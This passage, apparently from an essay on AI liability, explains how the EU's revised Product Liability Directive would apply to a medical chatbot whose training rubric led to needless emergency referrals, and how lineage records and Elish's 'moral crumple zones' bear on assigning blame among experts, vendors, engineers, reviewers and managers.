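The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies strict liability to software. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (the text said December 9 until a correction in May 2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies a product makes it count as new. Retraining an older model on new rubrics could therefore bring it under the directive if the retraining created an unforeseen hazard.

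According to the directive's recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, software includes AI systems, even if people only use them over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. But information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the contents of an e-book. A developer might argue that a chatbot's medical advice is information too. That argument seems weak when the model composes the advice itself, since the harm then comes from how the software behaves, but courts have not had a chance to decide.

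The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a patient couldn't claim for just the bill from a needless hospital visit. They might have a claim if a needless scan caused a serious allergic reaction. Many behaviors that developers would like to trace, such as flattery or political bias, rarely cause such damage.

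The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not what caused the defect. Contrary to Matthias's position, the European Union also holds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. The developer of the chest-pain model would struggle to prove this, because a few hundred test questions would reveal the needless referrals, even if their source remained unknown. A developer that can still update the model after release must also prove that the defect could not have been discovered during that period.

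If another company builds the model into a medical app, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. Neither can use its terms of service to avoid paying, which removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers for this kind of damage.

It is less clear whether a patient could also sue a rubric vendor. The maker of a defective component is liable, and a component can be intangible, but a rubric influences the model during training without becoming part of it. Even if a court treated the rubric as a component, the vendor could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the model's design or the developer's instructions.

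### When a missing record counts against the developer

Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has. According to the European Union's recitals, this includes documents the developer would have to compile from existing records. A court could, for example, ask for a list of every criterion about urgent care with the judge's verdicts on it. The court has to keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the model is defective.

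This presumption might not apply to a developer that never kept a lineage record, because it has nothing to withhold. Another presumption applies to products that break mandatory safety rules, including rules on logging how a product operates. But a lineage record documents training rather than operation, and no law discussed earlier clearly requires one.

The missing record is more likely to matter under a third rule. The court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty in proving it after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity. Claimants don't have to prove this difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

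The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and may need the lineage record to do so. Suppose a patient's lawyers show that the model sends 11% of people with pulled muscles to the emergency room, while comparable models send 2%. The developer replies that its physicians deliberately chose caution because pulled muscles and heart attacks can feel alike. If it has a lineage record, it could show which physicians' criteria reflected that choice and how the rubric judge applied them; otherwise the court has only its word. The developer might still lose even with the record, because under strict liability a careful process is no defence if the product is unsafe.

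These rules may encourage some developers to keep fewer records, because refusing to hand over an existing record leads directly to a presumption of defect, while never creating one only makes that presumption more likely. Legislators could correct this by making lineage records a mandatory safety requirement aimed at preventing such injuries, so that failing to keep one would also trigger the presumption.

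### If the developer always pays, who takes care?

Holding only the developer responsible weakens its employees' incentive to act responsibly. Thompson argues that when only an organization answers for a failure, its members are either all to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. He criticizes the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 for deliberately avoiding blaming individuals, which he thinks made its report a less useful guide for later decision makers.

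A vendor that never hears which of its criteria were bad has a strong incentive to write criteria quickly. The developer may not learn much either, since it could treat compensation as a running cost and leave the rubric unchanged.

Under the European Union's directive, a company that has compensated someone can seek reimbursement from others liable for the same damage, and a developer can put similar terms in its contracts with vendors. But the developer would have to show that the vendor's criteria caused the defect, which nobody could do. An expert earning $86 an hour also couldn't cover the cost of a serious injury.

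It is more practical to judge people on how they did their own part of the work. Thompson recommends describing outcomes more specifically. For example, it may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Without retraining a model, an investigator could learn from lineage records and test logs that an author never tried a criterion on the judge, or that an engineer replaced the judge without rechecking the criteria. The developer can correct such lapses straight away, even if it never learns whether they caused the needless referrals.

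### Blaming the nearest human

Detailed records of individual work also make it easier to blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame the failure of an automated system on a human who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver in a crash, but here the nearest operator takes the blame and the technology is protected.

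One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct gauge of the water level. They wrongly concluded from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, and the designers had built a control room that hid what was happening. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on them obscured the role of the people who had shaped their choices.

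Experts who write criteria can end up in a similar position. If they don't see the verdicts during training, they can't tell that the judge gives credit only for referrals to the emergency room. The lineage record lists a physician's code beside the original criterion but only model names beside the later version and the judge. When the needless referrals come to light, someone looking for a person to blame will therefore find the physician first.

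Reviewers are at risk of being blamed too. Elish discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the automated system and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges. A reviewer who has 60 hours to approve 36,000 model-written criteria can spend only six seconds on each. Requiring that reviewer's signature would give the developer someone to blame without making the criteria safer.

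To avoid this, an investigation should compare what each person did with what they could have changed:

| Who | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who drafts a criterion | Its medical content and original wording | Whether it was sound as written |
| Vendor | Instructions, deadlines and its own review | Whether its experts had the time and guidance to do the work well |
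| Engineers who run rubric expansion and the judge | How criteria change and how the judge applies them | Whether they tested both and acted on known errors |
| Reviewer at the developer | Approval of criteria for training | Whether they checked what they could and reported what they couldn't |
| The developer's managers | The process as a whole, including staffing and release | The finished model's behavior |

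In the example, the physician's criterion was sound. The people most clearly at fault are the engineers who never tested the judge on the new wording and the managers who released the model without checking how it handled pulled muscles.
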